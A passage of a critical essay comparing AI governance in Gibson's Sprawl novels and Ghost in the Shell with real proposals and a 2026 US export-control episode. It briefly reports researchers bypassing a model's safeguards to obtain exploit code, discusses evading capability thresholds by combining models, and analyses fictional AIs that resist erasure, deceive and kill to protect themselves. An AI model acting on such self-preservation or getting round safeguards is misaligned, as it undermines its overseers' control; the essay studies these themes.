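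The last difficulty is also the weakness of Gibson's register. Programs can copy themselves, change their own code and send parts of themselves to other machines, so the Registry may be unable to tell whether the program that caused an accident is the one it certified. Karnow proposes checking programs' messages instead of trying to identify the programs themselves. Every message from a certified program would carry an encrypted tag, and gatekeepers across the network would reject any message without one. The check would not depend on where the program was or how it had changed. He admits that the checking might be costly.

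Gibson's Registry forbids an AI to become smarter, while Karnow's sets no limit but charges a higher premium for more intelligence. Karnow's approach suits hotels and airlines, because money can repair their losses, but it is much less suited to Michèle's fear of an AI that nobody can control. A fund that pays out after the harm is done would not protect anyone from such an AI, and it is hard to imagine a premium that would cover one.

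Anat Lior (2022) lists Karnow's "Turing Registry" first among current suggestions for insuring AI, ahead of British legislation on self-driving vehicles and a compensation fund proposed by the European Parliament. Like Karnow, Lior supports compensation without proof of fault, but argues against a special scheme for AI. Lior's reasons are that regulators and insurers lack the knowledge, resources and time to design one before AI is everywhere, and that existing policies already cover most of the activities AI will take over. Britain built on existing insurance in 2018 when it extended ordinary motor policies to automated cars. On this view, a hotel should be able to rely on much the same kind of insurance whether a faulty program or a careless clerk loses its bookings.

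Lior also expects insurers to make AI safer, because they can demand precautions before they will pay. Karnow considered similar conditions, such as backups and security controls at the sites that programs visit, but worried that strict ones would defeat the purpose of intelligent programs. Lior's argument depends on insurers being able to price the risk, and AI is changing so fast that past claims may be a poor guide.

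### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government briefly did something closer to Gibson's version. On 9 June, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released a new AI model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive computer security work. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had much stronger safeguards.

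On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and complained that it gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm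 warned clients that the order might also cover software that passed requests to the models without its users noticing.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Most of the public detail about the reasons for the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in downplaying the problem, but its claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to test.

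The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records the order as revoked that day. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These included giving government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

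The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Pesce's reading

Mark Pesce, a technology writer, saw these events as the Turing Registry coming into being. His essay *Turing Police* (The Watershed, 2026) opens with Case's arrest and predates the government's withdrawal of the order. Pesce links the order to a closed G7 meeting a few days later, where the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind floated proposals for an American-led coalition to govern the most advanced models. He sees the order as the police and the meeting as the beginnings of the registry, and says it is common in a crisis for the police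 to come first.

The comparison is partly right. A government used its power to control access to a particular AI, immediately and without giving detailed reasons, and senior people were discussing an international body. But the Commerce Department had no register of AIs and no treaty behind it. It acted for one country, and its order applied to people according to their nationality, which the Turing agents never give as a reason. The matter also ended in a negotiated agreement. The main difference is the danger each regime is meant to prevent. The Turing agents fear an AI that wants to grow. Nobody suggested that Fable 5 was trying to get out, and the American officials seem to have feared people who might use an AI to attack computers.

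The bypass is the part of the episode that most resembles Case's crime, if any part does. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model behind different safeguards, so bypassing Fable's safeguards gives a user access to something the model could already do. Case is also hired to remove a restriction from an existing machine, but he does it for the machine's benefit, while a person who bypasses safeguards does it for their own. In June, researchers at a large company discovered the bypass, and the government responded by restricting the model.

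Pesce's more original argument is that AI will be divided into three tiers and that these tiers will not hold. He expects small models that run on phones, such as Google's Gemma 4, to be unregulated, stronger ones to be regulated, and the strongest to be restricted to a few approved users. One registry will license the models and another will license the people who use them. But a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and keeps it working on a task, can make a modest model perform like a much better one. Different models can also work together. Pesce's example is Fusion, an OpenRouter product that combined Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, he says, scored better than Fable 5 alone.

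If two permitted models can do together what only a restricted model can do alone, a regulator cannot learn enough by testing each model separately. Almost every application would need its own approval. Pesce thinks that in many fields the cost of this could exceed the savings from using AI, and that governments may discourage or even ban techniques for combining models. He does not mention *Neuromancer*, but the same problem occurs there, since the Registry has entries for both AIs but no way to deal with the two combined.

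Pesce's evidence is weaker than his argument. One of the two models in the Fusion example was Fable 5, which was under restriction when he wrote, so the result shows that a combination can beat its best member on some tests, but not that two models from a lower tier can reach a higher one. Pesce says only that this seems likely. A better score on general tests also doesn't necessarily mean a dangerous new ability. Still, Pesce is right that a threshold for models alone would be easy to evade, and anyone who writes a law with capability thresholds will have to decide whether they apply to models or to whole systems.

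### A crime in the novel and a business in 2026

Gibson's world differs most from the real one in outlawing the act that the Registry exists to prevent, conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence. In ITPro's *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws*, written shortly before the novel's fortieth anniversary, Steve Ranger doubted that this would ever become a crime. The June order restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not make such a conspiracy a crime or stop Anthropic from training better models.

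Frontier labs are in the business of augmenting AI, and they increasingly use AI to do it. Their engineers openly use current models to write code for the next ones.

The charge that the agents read out to Case would make all the staff of such a lab conspirators. The Flatline's version of the rule is narrower, since it concerns an AI that looks for ways to make itself smarter. A model that writes code for a lab does so on the staff's instructions, and the successors it helps to build are different models, so a lawyer could argue that the rule doesn't cover it. Michèle probably wouldn't accept that argument, because she objects to people who help such a thing to grow, and it would make little difference to her whether the result was the same model or a successor.

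Gibson's characters take for granted that governments would see this danger early and agree on a treaty, and that companies would accept a permanent limit on their most valuable machines. Neither has happened in reality. In the novel, AI is powerful and old, and Ashpool remembers paying billions for his AIs when the idea was still "rather a racy concept". Nobody seems to be competing to build better ones, which makes a ban on augmentation much easier to believe in.

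### If there is no single machine to destroy

ITPro raises a further objection to anything like the Turing police. Gibson's AIs run on mainframes at known addresses, but a modern model is not confined to one computer, so there is no single machine to wire the shotgun to. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored in files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run another copy.

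The objection is decisive for models whose developers publish the weights, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It is weaker for models that a company keeps to itself. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and they lost access on the day the order arrived because Anthropic and its cloud partners ran the copies they had been using. The government only had to write to the company that controlled access, and did not need to find or destroy a machine.

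A letter of this kind works only if the company obeys and nobody has stolen the weights. It also assumes that the model will not interfere, and the agents on the bridge die because they assume the same. Such a letter suspends a model without destroying it. Anthropic still had Fable 5 throughout those 18 days and switched it back on when permitted.

Karnow's tagged messages also address the same problem, since gatekeepers can turn away an unlicensed program without knowing how many copies exist. But the gatekeepers cannot stop someone from running a copy on a private computer. They also cannot stop a program from persuading a licensed user to carry its messages, as Wintermute persuades people to open doors it cannot open itself.

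Access controls also reach only the companies that a government can command. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. The Commerce Department could cut off access to Fable 5 with one letter, but nobody could have withdrawn Kimi from its users, because its developer publishes its models' weights.

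## After the merger in Count Zero and Mona Lisa Overdrive

At the end of *Neuromancer*, Wintermute and its twin have merged into a single mind, which tells Case that it is now the whole matrix. Gibson set two more novels in the same world, and in both that single mind is gone. *Count Zero* (1986) takes place seven years later, and *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988) about seven years after that. Their main characters include a mercenary, a disgraced art dealer, a teenage hacker and a prostitute, most of whom see only a small part of what the machines are doing.

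### The spirits in the matrix

In *Count Zero*, hackers in the matrix have begun to meet things that nobody owns. The Finn says that for seven or eight years all the best new hackers have had allies there and made deals with them. He adds that ten years ago, anyone who claimed to talk with ghosts in the matrix would have seemed crazy. Lucas and Beauvoir, two priests from the Projects, a vast New Jersey housing complex, know these allies as the loa, the spirits of Haitian Vodou. A loa may enter a believer, called its horse, and speak through that person. Jackie, a dancer who works with the priests, is the horse of the snake spirit Danbala.

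Bobby Newmark, a beginner who calls himself Count Zero, tries out a borrowed program and runs into black ice. He is close to death when he hears a girl ask what he is doing, and she frees him. The girl is Angie Mitchell, who thinks she dreamed it. Her father, Christopher Mitchell, is the star researcher at Maas, the world leader in biochips, which are computer components made from living material. His genius is partly a fraud, because the loa taught him. In return, he built a biochip network into his daughter's brain. A scan shows it as long chains of something like a cancer. He told Angie it was there because she wasn't smart enough. It lets her enter the matrix without a computer and lets the loa talk through her.

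The pattern in her head is called a vévé, a religious term. Van Weelden (1996) explains that in Vodou these drawings call a spirit and serve as an altar for offerings to it.

Beauvoir says the Turing Registry's people still constantly screen AIs to make sure none gets too smart. But the loa have no owner and no mainframe at a known address, and the Registry plays no part in what follows.

### Virek and the boxmaker

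Josef Virek, an immensely rich collector, survives only in vats outside Stockholm. He explains that the cells of his body have opted for "the quixotic pursuit of individual careers". He owns several small boxes that resemble the work of Joseph Cornell, an American artist who arranged found objects behind glass. He hires Marly Krushkova, a Paris dealer ruined by a forged Cornell, to find out who makes the boxes, because he believes the maker can get him out of his body.

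Marly follows the trail into orbit, to an abandoned part of the Tessier-Ashpool computer system. A machine with many arms is picking objects out of a weightless cloud of the family's belongings and assembling them into boxes. The belongings include a kid glove, a perfume stopper and an armless doll. The machine tells her that it was once everywhere, "but the bright time broke". The other fragments send it new things but won't speak to it. "They plot with men, my other selves, and men imagine they are gods," it says. It has no interest in Virek's plan to code his personality into its fabric, and says that at best he would resemble the least of its broken selves.

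Virek dies before he can try. His defences kill Jackie in the matrix and pull Bobby into the simulated park where Virek receives visitors. Baron Samedi, the loa of graveyards, follows Bobby in, says through Bobby's mouth that Virek has killed the horse of Samedi's cousin, and shuts off Virek's life support in Stockholm.

Samedi gives a reason that any believer would understand, but the loa also had a practical one, since Virek was about to capture one of them. They may have sent out the boxes as bait to draw him into the open, though the boxmaker says only that perhaps it does their bidding. In *Antimancer*, the fullest critical essay on the novel, Csicsery-Ronay (1995) lists other things Gibson leaves unexplained, such as how Virek connected the boxes with biochips and why the other fragments refuse to talk to the boxmaker.

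### "When It Changed"

By *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, people call the moment the matrix came alive "When It Changed", and they disagree about what happened. Angie is now a star of simstim, a form of entertainment that records a performer's sensations. She asks about the stories, and Continuity, an AI owned by her employer, Sense/Net, sorts them into two kinds. In one, the matrix has inhabitants, like the hidden people of folklore. In the other, it has a god that is all-knowing and all-powerful, but only within the matrix. Continuity points out that cyberspace exists only through human agency. It says that it would be part of such a being if one existed, but would not necessarily know, and that it does not know.

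Both beliefs already have followers in *Count Zero*. Lucas and Beauvoir deal with hidden people. Wigan Ludgate, a former hacker who lives on the boxmaker's station, believes that God lives in cyberspace. He made his fortune by emptying several million tiny African bank accounts, which brought down at least three governments, and came to his belief after two years on the beach at Cannes.

The loa Mamman Brigitte gives Angie the closest thing to an inside account of the breakup. She says that a single consciousness existed briefly, became aware of another, and then broke apart. Each fragment looked for a form, and the symbols of Vodou fitted best of all those that people had stored. The fragments cannot explain the breakup because only the single mind had known the other one, and it no longer exists. Gibson explained little more in a 1986 interview, from which Csicsery-Ronay quotes the remark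 "The center couldn't hold".

The plot of *Mona Lisa Overdrive* centers on the aleph, a huge and extremely expensive block of biochips that holds a whole simulated world, separate from the matrix. Its name comes from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a point that contains all other points. 3Jane, who gave up the password in *Neuromancer*, is dead but continues inside the aleph as a recording. She envies Angie, who might become central to the new minds' affairs, and arranges to have her kidnapped. Bobby has stolen the aleph and lies unconscious in a derelict factory, constantly connected to it.

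When the aleph joins the matrix, it shows up as a shape larger than any corporation's, and one hacker guesses that three-quarters of humanity is watching. Angie and Bobby die, but versions of them live on in the simulated world. The novel ends as they set off by car to meet the other mind, along with the Finn and Colin, an artificial companion the size of a remote control. Colin says the mind is in Centauri. The Finn says it's hard to explain why the matrix split up when it met this mind, but that they will get the idea when they arrive.

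### A mind that does not take over

The agents who arrested Case feared what an AI would become if it could grow without limit. In the sequels, the merged AI has split into many entities, none of which tries to rule. Most trade favours with hackers, and one makes art. The original mind broke up because of a discovery several light years away, which suggests that humans were not its main concern.

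Business continues much as before. Virek's agents give up after his death, but Maas and its rivals survive. In *Count Zero*, companies kill for biochips. Seven years later, in *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, the Maas logo is everywhere, and a Japanese gangster gives his daughter a biochip companion for her flight to London. When Sense/Net loses Angie, it replaces her with Mona, a prostitute whom 3Jane's people have surgically altered to look like Angie.

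The loa are dangerous, though. They had a man rewire his own child's brain, and they killed Virek when he threatened them. This fits the argument that almost any capable AI will protect itself and acquire what it needs. But the loa stop well short of acquiring everything, and Gibson never explains why.

The AIs may leave people alone because they aren't capable of doing otherwise. Blatchford (2005), in the doctoral thesis *An Analysis of Selected "Cyberpunk" Works by William Gibson*, calls them absurdly bad planners. They would have lost everything if Angie had died or Virek had captured the boxmaker, yet they steer Angie into one siege in *Count Zero* and another in *Mona Lisa Overdrive*. Wintermute also preferred to improvise, so their carelessness may be inherited. But Blatchford suspects that Gibson faced a dilemma, because strong AIs might oppress people and weak ones could do little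 to help them. A thriller also needs its human characters to matter. Because Gibson had good reasons to limit his AIs' abilities, these novels are poor evidence that a superintelligence would leave people alone.

Continuity claims that such a god would have power only inside the matrix, but Blatchford argues that in a society that runs on information, total power over the network ought to mean power over everything. Virek's death supports this argument, because the loa reach him in his vat in Sweden through the machines that keep him alive.

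### Religion as a working language

On the most sympathetic reading, the Vodou gives people a practical way to deal with minds they cannot understand. Beauvoir tells Bobby that it has nothing to do with salvation or transcendence: "What it's about is getting things done." Lucas then translates it into technical terms, telling Bobby he can think of Danbala as an icebreaker, a program for getting through ICE, of Jackie as the deck it runs on, and of cyberspace as the world. Lucas warns that the same words also mean other things, which Bobby doesn't need to understand. Csicsery-Ronay argues that speaking the languages of religion and street technology at once keeps the real world and cyberspace distinct.

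The religion works up to a point, because the loa seem to keep its rules and someone who knows those rules can draw conclusions from them. Jackie concludes that Lucas is dead from the way the loa come to her, since there are pacts about such things and they would not approach her like that if he were alive.

But no one can tell from the rules what the loa want. The critic John Christie, whom Csicsery-Ronay quotes at length, asks what humans could have to exchange with them and why they wish to ride Angie's consciousness at all. Neither novel really answers these questions. Jammer, a retired hacker who shelters the group in his nightclub, has less flattering theories. The loa may have shaped themselves to what believers wanted to see, somebody powerful may be tricking the believers, or the loa may be viruses that got loose, replicated and became smart. By Brigitte's account, his first guess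 is at least half right, since the fragments did choose these forms. Lucas and Beauvoir can therefore be good at dealing with the loa and still be wrong about what the loa are. Familiar names may also make the loa too easy to trust. Jackie trusts them completely and is killed anyway, though they avenge her.

A discussion question in Cyberartsweb's *Religion, Spirituality, and Technology in the Sprawl Trilogy* extends the parallel by casting the joined AI as Gran Met, the supreme God of Vodou. The comparison fits in that both have little interest in human affairs. It fails in one respect, because Gran Met exists alongside the loa, while the joined AI had to break up before any loa could exist.

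The novelist Rudy Rucker, another of the original cyberpunks, reread the trilogy in 2023 and was struck by the ghosts. He wondered what would happen if self-perpetuating patterns really formed on the internet. This idea is close to Jammer's virus theory and doesn't depend on religion.

### Did Gibson avoid the question?

*Neuromancer* left readers wondering what a freed mind would do to the world. Blatchford argues that the sequels keep putting off the answer. The AI that had been everything in the matrix shrinks to a god with limits and then leaves for the stars, which makes it irrelevant to the poor and damaged people the third novel describes in careful detail. Csicsery-Ronay makes a similar complaint about *Count Zero*, asking of the loa's defeat of Virek, "But for what?" The epilogues send Marly back to dealing in art and Angie into show business.

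The Marxist critic Darko Suvin was harsher about the religion in an essay from the late 1980s (reprinted in Suvin 2022). In passages that Blatchford quotes, he says that voodoo spoils much of *Count Zero* and that religion connects people "outside of and against history", where they cannot change their circumstances. Blatchford replies that Beauvoir's Vodou is down to earth and belongs to the street. The text supports this reply, at least in *Count Zero*, where the priests mainly get things done for people who have nobody else to ask. In a note added in 2008, Suvin says the essay was what he could grasp at the time and that Gibson's interesting later works can counterbalance the trilogy's loss of utopian hope.

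The charge of evasion is fair when it concerns the cause of the break-up. When Angie asks her companions in the car whether they are telling her the truth, the Finn replies only that they'll be there "in a New York minute". The charge is less fair when it concerns the fate of the human world, because the joined mind had already told Case in the last pages of *Neuromancer* that things weren't different. Gibson's answer from the start was that very little would change for people. That answer may be implausible, and it was certainly convenient for a writer who wanted to reuse the setting, but he keeps to it in the sequels.

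### A borrowed religion

By his own account, Gibson came to Vodou through a *National Geographic* article that he pulled from a box of scraps while writing *Count Zero*. Csicsery-Ronay says that the novel strips Vodou of its history and substitutes stories about technology and salvation. He also cites Kathleen Biddick, who asks whether putting the loa in cyberspace is a gesture of solidarity with a religion that enslaved Africans carried across the Atlantic, or another case of colonisers taking the powers of the colonised.

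The novelist Samuel Delany made a similar complaint about *Neuromancer* in a 1993 interview. He objected that its Rastafarians include no women, seem ignorant of computers and do what Wintermute wants because it can imitate their music. Csicsery-Ronay finds that *Count Zero*, published seven years before the interview, had already corrected these faults almost point by point. Jackie, a woman, is an important character, Gibson explains the religious terms respectfully, and the believers are at the centre of events.

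Gibson's Vodou priests don't accept the contrast Mizrach starts from in *Ghost in the Machine*, between the "primal" world of Vodou and the cool, mechanical future. When the Finn describes the new presences in the matrix, Lucas answers, "For us, the world has always worked that way." He knows icebreakers as well as he knows spirits. But *Ethnic Characterizations in Neuromancer and Count Zero* observes that the identity of *Count Zero*'s Black characters is closely tied to their practice of Vodou, and they have little life in the book apart from it. Haiti's history hardly comes up in the novel.

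Blatchford defends Gibson by arguing that twentieth-century writers borrowed from everywhere, but he thinks Gibson used the religion's vocabulary mainly to make the AIs seem sublime. The ending of the trilogy supports that reading. By then the Finn is calling the loa "hoodoos", and neither they nor any of their priests are in the car that leaves for Centauri.

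## The Puppet Master in Ghost in the Shell

The Puppet Master, the AI in *Ghost in the Shell*, asks a government for legal protection, whereas Wintermute breaks the law to get free and the loa of Gibson's sequels ignore the law. Speaking from a damaged artificial body in a police laboratory, it tells a group of officials that it is alive and requests political asylum. Masamune Shirow first told the story in a manga that ran from May 1989 to December 1990. Mamoru Oshii adapted it into an animated film in 1995, and in 2026 the studio Science SARU made a television series that stays much closer to the manga.

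### Cyberbrains, Section 9 and Section 6

The story takes place in Japan around 2030. Many people have a cyberbrain, a mechanical casing around the brain that connects it to the network, and some have replaced the rest of the body as well. The artificial body is called the shell, and the ghost is the self or consciousness that a person keeps after the original body is replaced. Criminals can break into a cyberbrain to read, alter or replace its owner's memories and will, which is called ghost hacking.

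Major Motoko Kusanagi leads the assault team of Public Security Section 9, a secret police unit under Daisuke Aramaki that deals with terrorism and computer crime. Apart from her brain, her whole body is artificial, and the state owns it. In the film she says she can resign if she gives back her shell and the memories it holds. Section 6, under Nakamura, does the foreign ministry's covert work.

### How a spy program becomes a refugee

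Section 6 commissioned Project 2501, a program for espionage and political manipulation. The program hacks people's ghosts and uses those people as tools. One victim is a garbage collector who believes he has a family, though he never had one. The police assume a human hacker is responsible and call him the Puppet Master.

In the film, the program becomes aware of itself while travelling through the network. Its programmers regard this as a fault and try to isolate the program. It can't get past Section 6's barriers, so it takes over the factory of Megatech, which makes shells, and builds itself a female body. The body escapes onto a road, where a truck hits it. Section 9 collects the remains and finds signs of a ghost but no human brain.

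Nakamura arrives with a permit from the foreign minister and says that the ghost belongs to the hacker, whom his people lured into the shell. The shell then speaks up and contradicts him. It says that it is Project 2501, a life form born in the sea of information rather than an AI, and that it came to Section 9 of its own free will. While the officials argue with it, one of Nakamura's agents, hidden by camouflage, steals the body. Aramaki works out that Section 6 made the Puppet Master and now wants to destroy the evidence.

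The film barely explains how the program became self-aware, so the 2026 series adds a sequence from the program's point of view. The Japanese entertainment writer hidegomi (2026), in a round-up of viewers' reactions, describes technicians at a company called Neutron greeting it with the word "HELLO". It learns a board game, improves by playing against copies of itself, and then learns to go easy on its opponents, which the technicians take as a human touch. According to the fan blog Moe Sucks' *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 8* (2026), Nakamura complains that he did not pay for a champion board-game player. When the Puppet Master becomes too famous to be a useful spy, Nakamura orders his team to remove its personality, but by then it badly wants to preserve itself.

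The blogger asks why the Puppet Master's creators didn't foresee this. Omohundro argues that AIs will tend to protect themselves and their goals. Nakamura's order threatened both, which suggests that the creators should have foreseen it.

### The argument for asylum

When the program asks for asylum in the film, an official objects that it has merely been programmed to preserve itself. Its answer runs several ideas together. Spelled out, they are roughly these:

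1. DNA is also a program for preserving itself, so having such a program does not stop something from being alive.
2. Genes are the memory of a species, but what makes a human being an individual is personal memory.
3. Computers have created a new system of memory outside human bodies, so a program can have memories of its own.
4. Project 2501 preserves itself, has its own memories and knows that it exists.
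5. It is therefore a living individual, just as a human being is.

The program's request for asylum also depends on the unstated premise that the law should protect any living, thinking individual as it protects people.

The officials also reply that clever talk proves nothing about being alive, and that even if the program has a ghost, the country does not let criminals go free. The Puppet Master answers the first point by asking whether they can prove their own existence, when neither science nor philosophy can explain what life is. In the 2026 series this becomes "Modern science cannot define life." The post *The Ghost in the Shell* (2026), on another fan blog, With Eyes East, comments that we can't even define vegetables. The joke contains a fair objection, since people can recognize vegetables without being able to define them.

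The comparison with DNA does answer the first official, though. Evolution built a fear of death into him, and he does not conclude that he is a machine. He needs some other difference between himself and the program, and few remain in his world. Kusanagi's body was manufactured too. Human memories are no more trustworthy than the program's, because hackers can forge them. People there treat only a ghost as the mark of a person, and Section 9's technicians have just found something that looks like one. The officials could insist on human brain tissue, which the shell lacks, but they would then have to explain why tissue matters. In the film, even Kusanagi wonders whether a cyberbrain could generate a ghost by itself, and what being human would mean if it could.

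Animation also helps viewers accept that the Puppet Master has feelings. Christopher Bolton, in *From Wooden Cyborgs to Celluloid Souls* (2002), compares the cyborgs in Oshii's film to the figures of Japanese puppet theatre, which move audiences even though their operators are in full view. Oshii's animators drew Kusanagi and the Puppet Master by the same methods, so viewers who accept her feelings see little on screen that would justify denying the Puppet Master's.

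The Puppet Master's argument is much weaker as a proof. If DNA is a self-preserving program, then living things can be programs of that kind, but it doesn't follow that every such program is alive. An ordinary computer virus copies itself and hides from people who would delete it, but that doesn't make it alive. Memory doesn't prove that a program is alive either, since a library also stores plenty of information.

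Life is also the wrong thing to prove, because a moral claim presumably depends on whether the program can suffer or cares what happens to it. Bacteria are alive but have no claim to asylum, and companies can own property and sue without being alive. The only evidence the program offers is its own word that it is self-aware, and Section 6 built it to deceive. The officials are better placed to answer its challenge to prove their own existence. Each of them knows his own mind and can see that the others have similar brains and histories, which is some evidence that they have minds too. A program built differently can't rely on that resemblance to the same extent.

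None of this shows that the Puppet Master is lying. An official who took the uncertainty seriously might deny it citizenship but also refuse to hand it back to people who intend to erase it, though nobody in the room suggests this.

The remark about criminals is closer to real asylum law. The 1951 Refugee Convention excludes people who have committed serious non-political crimes before reaching the country of refuge. The Puppet Master could answer that it acted on Section 6's orders, but that would raise a stranger problem, because Section 6 is part of the government it is asking for protection.

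### Why it wants Kusanagi

In the film, Kusanagi finds the stolen body in an abandoned building, and Batou connects her brain to it. The Puppet Master admits that it is incomplete because it does not reproduce or die, which it considers basic to every living organism. This undercuts its earlier speech, because by that standard it was not yet fully alive when it asked for asylum.

Kusanagi points out that the Puppet Master can copy itself. It replies that copies are identical, so a single virus could destroy them all. Living things avoid this by producing offspring that differ from their parents and then dying to make room for them. The Puppet Master therefore proposes a complete merger of the two minds, after which Kusanagi will spread their varied offspring through the network and the program will eventually die.

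The 2026 series gives a fuller version of the argument. According to Moe Sucks' *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 10* (2026), the Puppet Master explains that cells multiplying forever, or humans accumulating knowledge without dying, would end in paralysis and failure. Its own system has none of the "fluctuations or play needed for aging or evolution", so it has no resilience against collapse. It could make each copy slightly different, but an outside threat might still wipe them all out.

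The worry about uniform populations is sound. Irish farmers in the 1840s grew genetically near-identical potatoes, and one disease destroyed most of the crop. Daniel Geer and six other security experts made the same point about computers in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), arguing that Microsoft's software was so dominant that a single flaw could spread almost everywhere.

Whether the program needs a human partner is less clear. Bacteria have evolved for billions of years mostly through copying errors as they divide, and a capable program could presumably introduce much larger changes than those. One merger also produces only one new mind, not a varied population. Kusanagi can offer a mind with a separate history and a physical brain that will age. The film suggests that the program also chose her because it thinks they are alike, which explains why it would want her company but makes her an odd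 choice if the aim is variety.

The Puppet Master cares more about the survival of its line than about its own, so its wish to die only appears to break the rule that an AI will protect itself. Wintermute similarly accepts its own end for the sake of the mind it will join. In the series, when Kusanagi calls the emergence of such an AI one of the greatest events in human history, Batou asks what happens if there are more of them: "We'd be looking at a genuine threat to humanity." His objection applies directly to the merger, whose whole purpose is to produce more such AIs. Neither the film nor the series really answers him.

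### Manga, films and the 2026 series

In the manga, Kusanagi meets the Puppet Master twice. The first time, Section 6 blows up the stolen body, and she connects to the program in its last moments. The contact nearly kills her, and Batou pulls her back. Later a camera catches her shooting a young terrorist in the head. She has to appear in court, where her superiors cannot protect her for long, so she fakes her death and goes into hiding. The Puppet Master, which she had thought extinct, then reaches her again and proposes the merger.

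Oshii combines the two meetings. The film has no scandal or trial, and the merger follows within hours of the asylum claim. He also gives Kusanagi doubts about whether her memories and self are real, so the merger becomes an answer to them. With Eyes East considers this a brilliant interpretation because the difficult talk about networks now serves her story. In the manga and the new series, she seems fairly comfortable with herself until the first contact unsettles her.

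The film and the manga also end differently. In the film, Kusanagi wakes in a child's body and tells Batou that she is neither the Major nor the Puppet Master. In the manga, Batou finds her an adult man's body, which he mistakes for a woman's.

In Shirow's manga, Kusanagi jokes, pulls faces and loses her temper, and Shirow fills the margins with technical notes. Oshii's Kusanagi is grave and rarely talks about anything but work or the soul. In *Science Saru's The Ghost In The Shell Exceeded Our Expectations* (Colbert, 2026), the critic Chris Person calls Oshii's version "transcendental, almost Catholic" and the manga goofy, busy and sexy.

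Oshii has said he sensed that this story of the future "carried an immediate message for our present world", and that few films, even from Hollywood, clearly showed the influence and power of computers. According to theghostintheshell.jp's *Mamoru Oshii’s Interview*, he aimed to increase information and immersion in the adaptation. Shirow has been generous about the changes, but he told the newspaper *Yomiuri* that he prefers Oshii's sequel, *Innocence* (2004), to the first film, as *Ghost In The Shell Creator Prefers The Sequel Film Over The Original* reports.

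Oshii and Shirow seem to disagree about whether real technology changes people. Oshii has said in an interview that it does, while Nikkei Asia's profile of Shirow is headlined *AI will not change humans, says “Ghost in the Shell” creator*. A headline is thin evidence of Shirow's opinion, but the view would fit his manga, whose characters keep much the same appetites in their new bodies.

The 2017 American live-action film, directed by Rupert Sanders, drops the AI. Its hacker, Kuze, is a man on whom a robotics company experimented before it built the heroine's body. The company also erased her memories. Kuze invites her to join him in a network he has made, and she declines. The film is about a company that lied to its victims, and Kuze's personhood is not in question because he was born human.

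The 2026 series was first broadcast on 7 July, according to its official website. It ended in September after ten episodes, which cover all of the first manga. Toh EnJoe, a science fiction novelist, wrote the scripts. The director, who works under the name Mokochan, told Kigasawa (2026) in an interview for the Japanese site Cho! Animedia that the manga has a main plot but depends on its side branches, including the notes in the margins. Mokochan thinks an adaptation that cuts any of them is no longer based on the original. The series therefore restores the court case, the second meeting and the male body. It makes few large additions, but one is the program's early life in the laboratory. This makes the Puppet Master easier to sympathise with than in either earlier version, because viewers come to know its personality before they watch Nakamura order its removal. Science SARU is making another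 *Ghost in the Shell* animation.

### Is Kusanagi's consent free?

The Puppet Master hacked other people's ghosts without asking, but it asks Kusanagi before merging with her. When she asks in the film for a guarantee that she will remain herself, it tells her there is none and that her wish to stay as she is limits her.

But her circumstances are terrible. In the film, a robotic tank has torn her body apart, and Section 6's snipers are on their way to destroy her brain and the Puppet Master's. She asks several sensible questions but never explicitly agrees before the merger. In the series, she is a brain in a crude robot head with limited battery power. Mould has ruined her spare body, and she believes the state is still hunting her. Moe Sucks notes that this is the closest she has ever come to real death, and that the Puppet Master manages to reach her only now.

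Desperate people can still make valid choices, as patients do when they agree to a dangerous operation. The Puppet Master did not send the snipers or the tank, and it does not threaten Kusanagi as Wintermute threatens Case. She had chosen to pursue it without waiting for help. Her life before the merger was not very free, since leaving her job would have meant giving up her body. In the seventh episode of the series, a man mistakes her for a sexy android, and Aramaki shouts at him that she is one of his team and "government property".

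A more serious doubt is whether the Puppet Master has already altered Kusanagi's mind by the time it asks her to merge. Section 6 built it to alter people's wills. In the series, her ghost is briefly entangled with the Puppet Master's during their first contact, and afterwards she behaves differently. She used to hate rain, but now she switches a simulated sunny scene to a downpour. She keeps sensing the Puppet Master's presence, and in this state she kills a suspect she was supposed to capture.

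Her speech in court sounds rather like the Puppet Master's philosophy. In Moe Sucks' *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 9* (2026), she tells the prosecutor that "it is the software that is life, its potential, that has meaning". She then argues that programmers had filled the boy with sewage and that she saved him by killing him. The speech shows where the asylum argument could lead if people took it too far. If a person is only software, a program may deserve protection, but anyone who judges a person's software to be bad can also claim a right to delete it.

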